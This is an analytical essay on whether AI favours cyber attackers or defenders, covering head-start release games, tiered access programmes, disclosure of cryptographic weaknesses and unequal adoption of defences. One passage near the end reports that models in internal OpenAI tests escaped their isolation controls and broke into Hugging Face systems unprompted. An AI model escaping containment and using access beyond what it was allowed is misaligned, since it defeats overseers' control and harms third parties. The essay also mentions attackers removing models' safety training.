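Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the optimistic case that AI could shrink attackers' advantage over defenders. Attackers have had that advantage because they can spend months of expensive human effort on a single flaw that defenders' automatic tools miss. If a model can find every flaw a skilled human can, defenders can find those flaws cheaply too. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who thinks defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively", though teams may first have to put most other work aside. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about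 open models & cyber risks?*, also expects the number of newly discovered flaws to level off eventually, but only after a long and steep rise.

On this view, the present danger is temporary. Defenders are working through decades of old flaws, and each fix opens a patch gap, so exposure rises before it falls. The danger will pass only if defenders remove flaws faster than new code adds them, which should be easier if developers run the same models on new code before releasing it. It also depends on future models not finding many flaws that today's can't. Mozilla expects they won't, because an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it has seen from Mythos Preview. This is only moderate evidence, since we can't infer much from one generation of models about what the next will find, and Firefox is easier to defend than most software because it has a dedicated security team and automatic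 updates.

The pessimistic case is that defenders install fixes too slowly. Attackers can now turn some fixes into exploits within hours, while a hospital or factory may still need weeks to install them. Qualys argues that the industry was wrong to assume it could stay ahead of attackers just by patching faster. Qualys has a commercial interest here because it sells tools for managing software flaws. But Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medical devices, industrial controls and other equipment that is hard to update. They expect these systems to become more exposed as the cost of building an exploit approaches zero. Defenders stay at this disadvantage only if developers keep publishing fixes for serious flaws and installation can't become much faster.

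In the first example, exposure per flaw rose from 13.9 to 41.1 days. If installation never gets faster, the number of exploitable flaws has to fall by about two thirds to bring total exposure back to where it was. That seems possible for a browser whose developers search every new version with a strong model. Developers can also prevent flaws without finding them one by one. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical parts of programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit.

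Both views could be right about different software. An online service that its owner can repair centrally has almost no installation period, so its users benefit at once when the number of flaws falls. A medical device that nobody can update gets no such benefit, because every flaw that attackers have learned about from a published fix stays open until someone replaces or disconnects the device.

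## Giving defenders a head start

The worked example compared a world where neither side had AI with one where both did, so the total was the same whichever side got AI first. The order matters once an estimator counts the harm done while only one side has it. If both sides get the same model on 1 January, the companies lose $126 million that year. If attackers get it six months before defenders, the companies lose $168 million. If defenders get it six months before attackers, the companies lose $93 million, because losses run at $60 million a year until July and $126 million a year after that. Compared with the $100 million baseline, losses for the year change by +$26 million, +$68 million and −$7 million respectively.

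The companies lose $126 million in the second year in every case, so the defenders' six-month lead saves the companies $33 million only once. Policy researchers call giving defenders this kind of lead *differential access*, which means that defenders get a capability earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else.

### Deadlines for publishing a flaw

Software makers have long had a head start on individual flaws, because a researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and publishes the details later. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long that protected period should last. In the model, a body acting in the public interest sets the deadline, and the maker then decides when to release a fix. Publishing at once would tell attackers about the flaw before users can protect themselves, while never publishing would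 give the maker little reason to hurry, and attackers may find the flaw while users wait. The best deadline is therefore between these extremes. In practice, 90 days has become the norm, sometimes with 30 more.

Landolt and colleagues argue that keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers don't already know about it, the maker can fix it before attackers find it, and attackers need longer to turn the fix into an exploit than users need to install it. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. But an AI company can still decide when attackers get its newest model, so Landolt and colleagues ask how long the company should make them wait.

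### A game about release dates

The decision about how long a head start to give defenders can be modelled as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond to it. The AI lab chooses a number of weeks, *W*. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker has to use the previous one until week *W*. If *W* is zero, the release is public from the start. The lab can also withhold the model from both.

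Defender and attacker then race over a few flaws for 48 weeks. Each side can attempt one step on one flaw per week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a fix is out, the attacker can also skip the search and work backwards from the fix.

Five rates set the speed of the race. Each is the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given week, and a side that fails can try again the next week. Shipping a tested fix always succeeds. Landolt and colleagues estimated the rates for five models, including these three:

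| Chance of success per week | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw (either side) | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Building an exploit | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Building an exploit from a fix | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| Writing a fix | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Testing a fix | 12% | 29% | 37% |

Users start installing a fix after it ships. If it ships in week *r*, the share of users who have it in a later week *t* is:

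$$\text{coverage} = \min\bigl(1,\ \rho\,(t - r)\bigr)$$

Here *ρ* is the share of all users who install the fix each week, which Landolt and colleagues set at 0.11, so everyone has it after about nine weeks. Before the fix ships, coverage is zero. In each week that the attacker uses a working exploit, the defender's reward is:

$$R = -d\,(1 - \text{coverage})$$

The defender loses the weekly damage *d*, reduced in proportion to the share of users who already have the fix. In all other weeks the reward is zero. With *d* set at 1, an attacker who strikes every week after a fix ships can do 4 units of damage before the last user installs it (8/9 + 7/9 + ... + 1/9).

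The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards, working out each side's best move in the last week, then in the week before, and so on to the start. They repeat this for every possible *W*. The lab chooses the one with the highest payoff:

$$U_{\text{lab}} = u_{\text{defender}} - c_{\text{delay}} \times W$$

The first term is the defender's welfare, which is the sum of its rewards minus a small penalty for each step it attempts. The second is the lab's loss from holding the model back, which is *c*<sub>delay</sub> per week.

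### Why equal access may not help

A step with a 31% success rate takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2, weeks on average. Adding up the times for each step gives the average time each side needs for one flaw, leaving aside the attacker's option of working from a fix.

| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Fix shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
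| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender upgrades, the defender finishes first. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, and hardly at all on the level they share. They describe equal access as a Red Queen's race, in which both sides run faster but the defender gains no ground.

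In the full game with two flaws, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o to 0.34 when both have Mythos Preview, while the defender's welfare improves slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. The calibrated results are therefore evidence that equal access increases attacks, but not that it leaves the defender worse off overall. The damage from attacks may still have grown, because the defender may take fewer steps with Mythos Preview, and that could account for the whole improvement of 0.57. Each step lowers the defender's welfare by 0.05. A defender with GPT-4o could be busy for all 48 weeks and lose up to 2.4, while one with Mythos Preview needs about 20 steps to fix both flaws and loses about 1.

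Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's extra steps, but those steps alone don't explain it, because at their estimated rates for GPT-4o the defender still finishes first on average. The attacker pulls ahead because the estimated rate for building exploits rises 6.5-fold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the rate for writing fixes rises only 3.4-fold. If both had risen 3.4-fold, the two sides would finish almost level, at 10.5 and 10.2 weeks. Whether equal access favours attackers therefore depends on how much each new model speeds up building exploits compared with writing fixes.

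### How long the head start should be

In the two-flaw game, the lab's best choice for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is to give the defender a 24-week head start. Compared with a public release, this cuts the defender's losses by 3.48, about a quarter, and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Keeping the attacker on the older model throughout would cut them by only slightly more, 3.75.

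With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. In both cases, the best window is slightly longer than the defender needs on average to fix the flaws one after another with the new model (10 weeks for one and 20 for two). That makes sense within the game, where the defender can do only one thing a week. Real software makers have hundreds of flaws and many people working on them at once, so the 168 days don't apply to them.

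The length of the window also depends on the cost of delay, for which there are no public data. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one from the band in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. If delay cost the lab nothing, a longer wait would never lower its payoff, because a weaker attacker can't do the defender more harm. A high enough cost would make immediate release best. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that their windows depend on this choice and that the method identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

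To test the result, they drew new rates from the spread of the estimates, 150 times for each move from one model to the next. A head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, and most often for the move to Mythos Preview. For that move, the middle 80% of the windows ran from 9 to 15 weeks in the case with one flaw. All the draws used the same cost of delay, so they don't test that assumption, which affects the window most directly.

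A separate sensitivity test is more useful for deciding what defenders should do with the time. Of the five rates, those for testing and writing fixes most affected successful attacks and the defender's welfare. This fits Project Glasswing, where the model found flaws faster than people could check and repair them. The rate for turning a fix into an exploit had the least effect, because an attacker who is slow at that can usually build an exploit independently. Defenders get little of the benefit of a head start if they only use it to find more flaws.

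### How far to trust the game

The rates come from five simulated security experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. Their disagreements show how much one model's answers vary with the role it plays, which is a poor measure of how wrong the answers might be. Some of the rates can be checked against reported times, and they make both the attacker and the defender look too slow. In the game, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about three and a half weeks on average to build an exploit from a fix. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, the same model's successful exploits took hours. Writing, testing and shipping a fix takes almost seven weeks in the game, while Anthropic reported an average of two weeks for serious flaws, though that average leaves out flaws still waiting for a fix.

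The installation rate is too favourable to the defender. Landolt and colleagues take 63 days, an industry average for the time to repair a flaw, and assume that *every* user has the fix by then. If users install at an even rate and the average user takes 63 days, the last user takes 126. The correct *ρ* would be about 0.06, and attackers would have twice as long to use each exploit.

Landolt and colleagues also let the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw. They accept that this overstates how well the defender would do, but argue that it doesn't affect the choice of release date because the protection comes from the gap in capability. They are probably right that a head start helps, but they are less convincing about how much, because a defender who can't see what the attacker is working on will spend part of the lead on flaws that nobody was going to use.

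Because the game is zero-sum, the attacker cares only about doing damage, not about cost or arrest. Real criminals would give up some attacks for those reasons, so the harm in the game is an upper bound on the harm they would do.

A more serious simplification is that there is only one defender, who gets the new model on the first day and uses it at once. Delay therefore hurts the lab but not defenders. In practice, most defenders are outside the programme and have to wait as long as attackers do. Those inside may also be slow to start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. Landolt and colleagues leave different kinds of defender, and competition between labs, to future work.

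The game is good evidence that a lead of some weeks can prevent a noticeable share of the harm when a new model speeds up attackers more than defenders. It can't establish how long the lead should be or how many dollars of prevented harm to subtract from a risk estimate.

### Access by level of risk

A lab that wants to give defenders a lead has to decide who counts as a defender. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, proposed a method in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). It matches the amount of access to how dangerous the capability is:

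- *Promote Access* is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, sometimes as open models, and encourages important defenders to use them.
- *Manage Access* is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who users are, controls what each can do, and gives priority to those whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- *Deny by Default* is for capabilities comparable to those of a leading state. Only a few users get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

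Defenders can benefit even at the most restrictive level. In one IAPS example, the owner of a very capable system lets almost nobody use it but runs simulated attacks for other organisations and tells them what it found. IAPS also warns that withholding a capability from defenders when attackers obtain it elsewhere makes organisations steadily more vulnerable, which it calls an "offensive overhang".

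Anthropic's current programme is mostly managed access. In October 2026, the company replaced its single level of access with three, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
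| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic generally keeps their data so that it can look for misuse. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. For Specialized Access, it reviews each organisation together with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier.

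This differs from the head start in the game. Anyone can use some of the same models, but safeguards block part of the security work, and they block less of it for approved users. The gap between the two sides therefore has no fixed end date and lasts until attackers can get past the safeguards or find an equally good model elsewhere. An estimator would have to model it as a difference in the five rates for the whole period, with the attackers' rates depending on how well the safeguards work.

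OpenAI has combined both methods. In April 2026 it began to focus less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). In August it delayed its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in testing. Days later it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an existing model (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). In September it announced Astra's broad release but limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

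In October OpenAI set out its reasoning in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals for governments. The company describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. It wants governments to use this time to give defenders access to advanced AI and to require AI developers, the companies that host models, and users to secure their systems.

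In the game, the lab sets *W* and the attacker waits. OpenAI's window closes when attackers get comparable abilities from anyone, so no single company controls when that happens. It could be well before a lab's planned release date.

### Weaknesses with no quick fix

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company's researchers had discovered weaknesses of this kind independently, during tests of models it had not yet released. An ordinary software update can't remove them, so users have to move to different algorithms. The companies recommend the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards rest on other mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

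The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm, have restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. They also strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move to the new standards themselves in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

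In the formula for the value of a fix, withholding the methods lowers *s*, the chance that a disclosure leads to an attack. Announcing that the weaknesses exist should raise *c*, the share of users who protect themselves, by giving them a reason to move sooner. But attackers also learn from the announcement that a search is worthwhile, and the secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the weaknesses. If the two labs found the same weakness, that would suggest rediscovery is likely, but it's unclear from the statement whether they did.

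Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other countries' labs are advancing too. In July, before this news, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. Anthropic was still publishing such results then. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help.

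Secrecy has made the December findings hard for outsiders to judge. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement by the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Outsiders can't calculate how much harm the discoveries prevent without knowing which algorithms are weak, what an attack would cost or how soon others could find one. Anthropic and OpenAI may be right to withhold those facts, but an estimator should then record the benefit as unknown.

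### When rivals catch up

A head start helps defenders little if attackers can soon download an equally good model. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones and that attackers can make them more useful by removing their safety training. Attackers have little reason to rely on closed models, which dedicated teams monitor for abuse. On this view, restricting closed models mainly deprives defenders of them.

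Events since April support the first part of the argument. A month after Glasswing began, testing suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). ExploitBench, the test Mosk cites, shows a wider gap between the two models. By August anyone could download GLM 5.3, the model that built working Firefox exploits in Epoch AI's test. A 168-day head start from Glasswing's launch would have run until 22 September. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts China's lag behind the leading US models at between zero and just under a year.

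A few months' lead can still be useful, because a flaw that defenders fix in that time stays fixed when attackers catch up. The lead also has to be long enough for users to install the fixes. Saxe proposes making closed models widely available while monitoring them for abuse, which would still give defenders some advantage over attackers who avoid monitored systems. The disagreement is mostly about how many defenders should have to wait. IAPS would relax restrictions on a capability once open models match it, since the restrictions would then hold back few attackers.

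### Leaks, and who chooses

Any organisation with early access could let an attacker in. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of doing so during the head start, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is then about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its June expansion. Widening a programme therefore protects more people but makes the head start more likely to end early.

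Small organisations such as hospitals, schools and water utilities often can't run these models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach many of them through security contractors. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto the contractors. Anthropic limits that risk by requiring separate approval for work on behalf of customers. In an approved service, the customer receives finished results and never gives the model instructions.

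What leaks also matters. A lab can cancel a stolen login, and records of its use may show what the attacker did, but the lab can't take back a stolen model. The 18% should therefore not count as an 18% chance of losing the whole benefit.

Keeping a model private has risks even when no attacker gains access to it. OpenAI's October proposals describe how, during internal tests, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack the company. This wasn't misuse, so a misuse estimate should exclude it, but anyone considering a longer period of private testing should take it into account.

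The companies running these programmes also decide whom to protect. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it bars majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models. OpenAI works with NATO and allied cyber agencies, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. A lab may favour large customers or its own government, and people elsewhere have no say.

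OpenAI's principle is to decide access by objective criteria and identity checks rather than case by case, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI turned to water, electricity and local government services, many of which have small staffs and budgets. Anthropic is offering grants for repairs to widely used open-source software, which would also protect people who have never applied for access. These measures reduce the problem, but the companies still write the criteria and pay for the help. Landolt and colleagues concede that, even in the game, a lab that weighs what it loses by delaying may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

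## Who gets the protection and who does not

A head start protects nobody who leaves the new tools unused. The worked example assumed that every company used AI, which cut the success rate of attacks by 40%. If only half the companies used it, and both halves faced the same attacks, the overall cut would be 20%. Expected harm would be $168 million instead of $126 million, and the defensive credit would halve, from $84 million to $42 million. The credit therefore has to include adoption, *a*:

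$$\text{credit} = H(1,0) \times d \times a$$

As before, *d* is the share of harm that the defence removes at companies that use it. Adoption should measure the share of *harm* that falls on those companies, which can differ a lot from their share of all companies. If the half of companies that adopted AI were already well defended and suffered only 30% of the losses, the credit would be about $25 million.

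Attackers need the same treatment, because the full $110 million increase in the example occurs only if all the criminals use AI. If harm rises in proportion to the share who do, the net change depends on both sides:

| | No companies use AI | Half use it | All use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of attackers use AI | +$11m | −$11m | −$33m |
| Half use it | +$55m | +$24m | −$7m |
| All use it | +$110m | +$68m | +$26m |

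With half the companies protected, the same two technologies can raise yearly harm by $68 million or lower it by $11 million.

The table assumes that criminals keep attacking the same companies. Suppose all the criminals use AI, half the companies are protected, and the criminals move 250 of their 1,500 attempts from protected companies to unprotected ones. Total harm rises from $168 million to $182 million, so the credit for defence falls by a third. Unprotected companies' losses rise from $105 million to $140 million. Companies can also benefit without adopting any defences themselves, as when the maker of a popular program repairs it with AI and sends the fix to customers automatically.

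### Why defenders may be slower

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that most discussion of AI and security focuses on companies like Google. They are more worried about what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes late. They cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. None of these measures requires AI, and a company that hasn't adopted two-factor login will probably be slow to adopt an AI system that monitors its network.

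Murphy and Stone think this neglect used to make some financial sense. Attacks needed skilled people at many steps, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. If breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $2,000 on average, a criminal looking for profit leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences haven't changed. A weakly defended firm's past losses are therefore a poor guide to its future ones, because they may be low only because attackers had more profitable targets.

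AI could help these firms too. Murphy and Stone expect it to check code before release, keep track of a company's machines and spot suspicious traffic. But when they wrote in 2025, AI was still much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Monitoring tools also have to fit each company's mix of systems, which takes money and the staff these companies lack.

Murphy and Stone's main case is Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. In 2017 it failed to patch one old application, and attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans. An AI inventory might well have found the forgotten system. But an audit years earlier had recommended automated patching tools and an accurate list of equipment, and Equifax had not acted on that advice. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that one company's failure doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a good example of an available defence that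 prevented nothing.

Even well-run organisations have reasons to delay using new defences. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a brief for the Washington research centre CSET, describes a scenario in which both sides gain capability but practical and organisational limits stop defenders from using theirs. A faulty patch or settings change can do as much damage as the attack it is meant to prevent, while a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Lohn therefore wants AI developers to earn more recognition for reliability than for new abilities, and wants governments to fund ways to patch systems without restarting them.

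The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defensive AI tools have no standard methods of quality assurance. This makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors, and attackers face no such obstacle. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave the example of hospitals, which have small security budgets and networks of many kinds of old equipment. These are all reasons to expect a delay, but an estimator can't work out its length from them.

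### Why defenders may have the advantage

Saxe, who wants AI companies to make strong models widely available, expects defenders to gain more than attackers because there are many more of them and they have more of the chips that run AI. Defenders also control the software and networks under attack, so they can check code before they release it. Saxe argues that they have more reason to change their methods too, since they are already losing, while a skilled team of attackers can break into almost any organisation with traditional methods. As evidence, Saxe points out that AI able to deceive people has been available for several years without transforming what attackers do.

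The argument about motive is stronger for skilled attackers than for others. Even if a skilled team can get into any company, its members don't have time to get into all of them. Murphy and Stone worry that AI removes this limit. Defenders' motives also differ. *Asymmetry by Design* expects strong incentives to lead top organisations to adopt frontier AI, but finds no such incentives among critical organisations with poor security, such as many small utilities and hospitals.

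Large organisations also usually have far more computing power than individual attackers, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025). But in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) questions whether that will be enough to keep defenders ahead. Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far, partly because most automated security tools needed little computing power and could run everywhere. The most capable new models are expensive to run, and a defender has to protect every system, while an attacker can spend the same money on a few.

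If a thorough AI search for flaws costs $1,000 per system, a company with 500 different systems would have to pay $500,000 to search them all, while an attacker could search five of them for $5,000. The advantage can shift to defenders when many companies use the same program, because its maker controls the code and can search it once on behalf of a thousand customers. Saxe's case is therefore strongest for widely used software and online services, and Withers's is strongest for software that a company built for itself.

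The balance also varies by task. Lohn notes that once an intruder is inside a company's network, the defenders can run large models on their own servers, while the intruder may have to use a small one or send data out and risk detection. Defenders can also slow suspicious connections, or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. An attacker who studies public code at home faces none of these restrictions. Withers expects attackers to gain more if AI can carry out whole attacks without human help, particularly attackers who don't mind collateral damage. Using one adoption rate and one value of *d* for all these tasks would miss most of what the two sides disagree about.

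### What each side has adopted so far

The most detailed evidence about criminals comes from their own forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 threads that matched AI-related search terms and were started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read several thousand of them. They found little sign that AI had disrupted cybercrime. Forum users mostly applied AI to schemes that already depended on automation, such as junk websites that earn advertising money, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Experienced programmers used it for routine coding, while beginners got more use out of ready-made attack scripts than out of AI. The researchers found no market for AI agents to run botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or launder money.

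Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum, up to January 2026. Only 0.30% of about 373,000 posts and comments mentioned AI. The hacking community accounted for 62% of these mentions, while the two communities devoted to defrauding banks and laundering money had eight between them. Monthly mentions across all nine communities had risen about twentyfold since ChatGPT came out.

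The 0.30% figure measures how often people on a forum named an AI product or technique. Entering it in the table above as the share of attackers using AI would be a mistake, because a criminal who writes scam messages with a chatbot has no need to mention it. The other study, by Hughes and colleagues, looked at the criminal underground but left out organised crime groups and states, which may use AI more and discuss it less.

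The evidence through 2025 supports Saxe's view that AI had changed less than many people feared, but the situation has changed since. Hughes and colleagues saw many forum users take up Claude for coding from January 2026, though mostly for ordinary software, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. In November, Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, reported on automated attacks by the 3AM ransomware group, whose victims included schools.

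CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a much higher figure than the forum studies suggest. A link to AI could mean anything from a translated ransom note to an attack that ran by itself, so the 84% doesn't measure how much harm AI added. Another headline, TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, describes attackers who launch so many AI-based attacks that they have no time to collect the ransom. If this is common, criminals' income will grow more slowly than the number of attacks. Victims' losses may still keep pace with attacks, because a school with locked files has to rebuild its systems even if nobody collects the ransom.

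The evidence on defenders is thinner. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes organisations adopting AI and automation at scale while their rules and expertise lag behind. It also warns of widening "cyber inequity" between organisations. These findings fit Murphy and Stone's account but don't give a value for *a*. A company that reports using AI for security may have an email filter or a system that searches all its code. To estimate *a*, researchers would have to ask what the tool does, which systems it covers and whether anyone acts on its findings.

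### A lower total with more losers

When adoption of AI defences is uneven, total losses can fall while many victims lose more. In another invented example, a group of well-defended firms and a group of weakly defended firms each lose $50 million a year. Attackers' use of AI would raise each group's losses to $75 million. The well-defended firms use AI to prevent 60% of that $75 million, and the others prevent about 13%, mostly through updates from software makers. Total losses fall from $100 million to about $95 million, but the weakly defended firms' losses rise to about $65 million.

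| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended firms | $50m | $30m | −$20m |
| Weakly defended firms | $50m | $65m | +$15m |
| Total | $100m | $95m | −$5m |

Net misuse risk is −$5 million, but the weakly defended firms lose 30% more than before. If there are 1,000 of them and 100 well-defended firms, about nine firms in ten are worse off. In that case, the average loss falls from $500,000 to $300,000 at a well-defended firm and rises from $50,000 to $65,000 at a weakly defended one.

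The total counts every dollar equally, but a loss that would barely affect a bank may bankrupt a small firm, so an estimator could reasonably give the small firm's losses more weight. In this example, the overall result changes from a benefit to a harm once a dollar lost by the second group counts for more than about $1.33 lost by the first (20 divided by 15).

Counting only company losses also leaves out some victims. Murphy and Stone note that when a firm leaks passwords or card details, its customers can suffer theft and fraud, and the firm often pays for little of it. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, drivers across the American South rushed to buy petrol. Such customers and drivers can't protect themselves by adopting better tools, because the company chooses them. If weakly defended firms pass on more harm to outsiders than well-defended ones do, even the total of −$5 million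 could have the wrong sign.

### Whether one victim's gain can offset another's loss

Subtracting is least controversial when the harm and the benefit go to the same person or organisation. If AI prevents $3 million in losses from break-ins at a hospital but causes $1 million in losses from fraud there, the hospital is $2 million better off. In the earlier example, the well-defended firms gain $20 million and the other firms lose $15 million. Economists sometimes call a change like this an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The well-defended firms could pay the others $15 million and keep $5 million. But this test doesn't require them to pay, and if they don't, the others remain $15 million worse off.

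Courts face a similar question when a wrongful act harms one person and benefits another, for example when a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital hits a pedestrian. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) finds that American courts treat such cases in three ways. In some, the wrongdoer must pay the victim in full but can recover money from the person who benefited. In others, the wrongdoer must pay in full and cannot recover anything. In the rest, the court deducts the benefit from what the wrongdoer owes, so the victim bears part of the loss for someone else's gain.

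Porat and Posner think a wrongdoer should generally end up paying only the net cost to society. If an act does $100 of harm to one person and brings another $80, that cost is $20. The victim can still be fully compensated, because the wrongdoer can pay them $100 and recover $80 from the person who gained. Under the same approach, the weakly defended firms would receive $15 million, paid from the $20 million that the other firms saved. An AI company that sells security tools already collects part of that saving in fees, but it has no matching duty to pay the firms that lost.

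Porat and Posner also argue that courts shouldn't deduct a benefit unless the wrongful act made it more likely, and usually shouldn't if the deduction would encourage people to neglect their own precautions. Difficulty in measuring the benefit can be a further reason to refuse. Because of such problems, they think courts are generally right to be reluctant, though they would allow deductions in many cases where courts now refuse them. Measurement is also a serious obstacle in estimates of AI misuse risk, because nobody can point to the break-ins that a defence prevented in the way that a firm can show its losses in its accounts.

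The same issue arises before any harm has happened. In *Offsetting Risks*, Porat considers a careless choice that adds 500 units of risk and removes 400. The law holds the person liable when the added risk leads to harm but gives no credit for the risk removed, so the person pays for 500 units of risk when the choice added only 100 overall. Porat regards this as a failure of the law. According to *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), a critical reply to a later article, Porat accepts that reasons of justice can sometimes excuse such mismatches. One such reason is corrective justice, the idea that whoever wrongs a person owes that person repair, whatever good the act did for others.

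The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to simple netting for a different reason. He holds that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Most people can accept the risk from other drivers on these terms, since they also travel by road and depend on ambulances and deliveries. Hansson's condition is less strict than a ban on any change that makes someone worse off, which would rule out almost every new technology.

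By Hansson's test, the −$5 million total isn't enough to decide whether the extra $15 million in losses is acceptable. It also matters whether the weakly defended firms gain from AI in other ways and whether they will get the protection later. If they prevented 60% of the harm, as the other firms do, their losses would fall from $65 million to $30 million. Society could spend up to $35 million a year on bringing them to that level without spending more than the losses prevented.

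## Counting biosurveillance and faster medicines against biological risk

AI may help scientists notice an outbreak sooner and design a medicine faster, but people still have to test the medicine, make it, deliver it and agree to take it. A vaccine can't reach millions of people within days, the way a software fix can reach millions of machines. An estimator should therefore credit AI with the number of days by which protection reaches people sooner, which can be far fewer than the days AI saves at one step.

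### Where defence enters the estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. Four of the model's six factors determine how many attacks to expect: the number of people of each type, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also carry out the rest of the plan, and the share who would try. For the other two, Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a release grows into an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people, and about 2.5 million deaths if it does.

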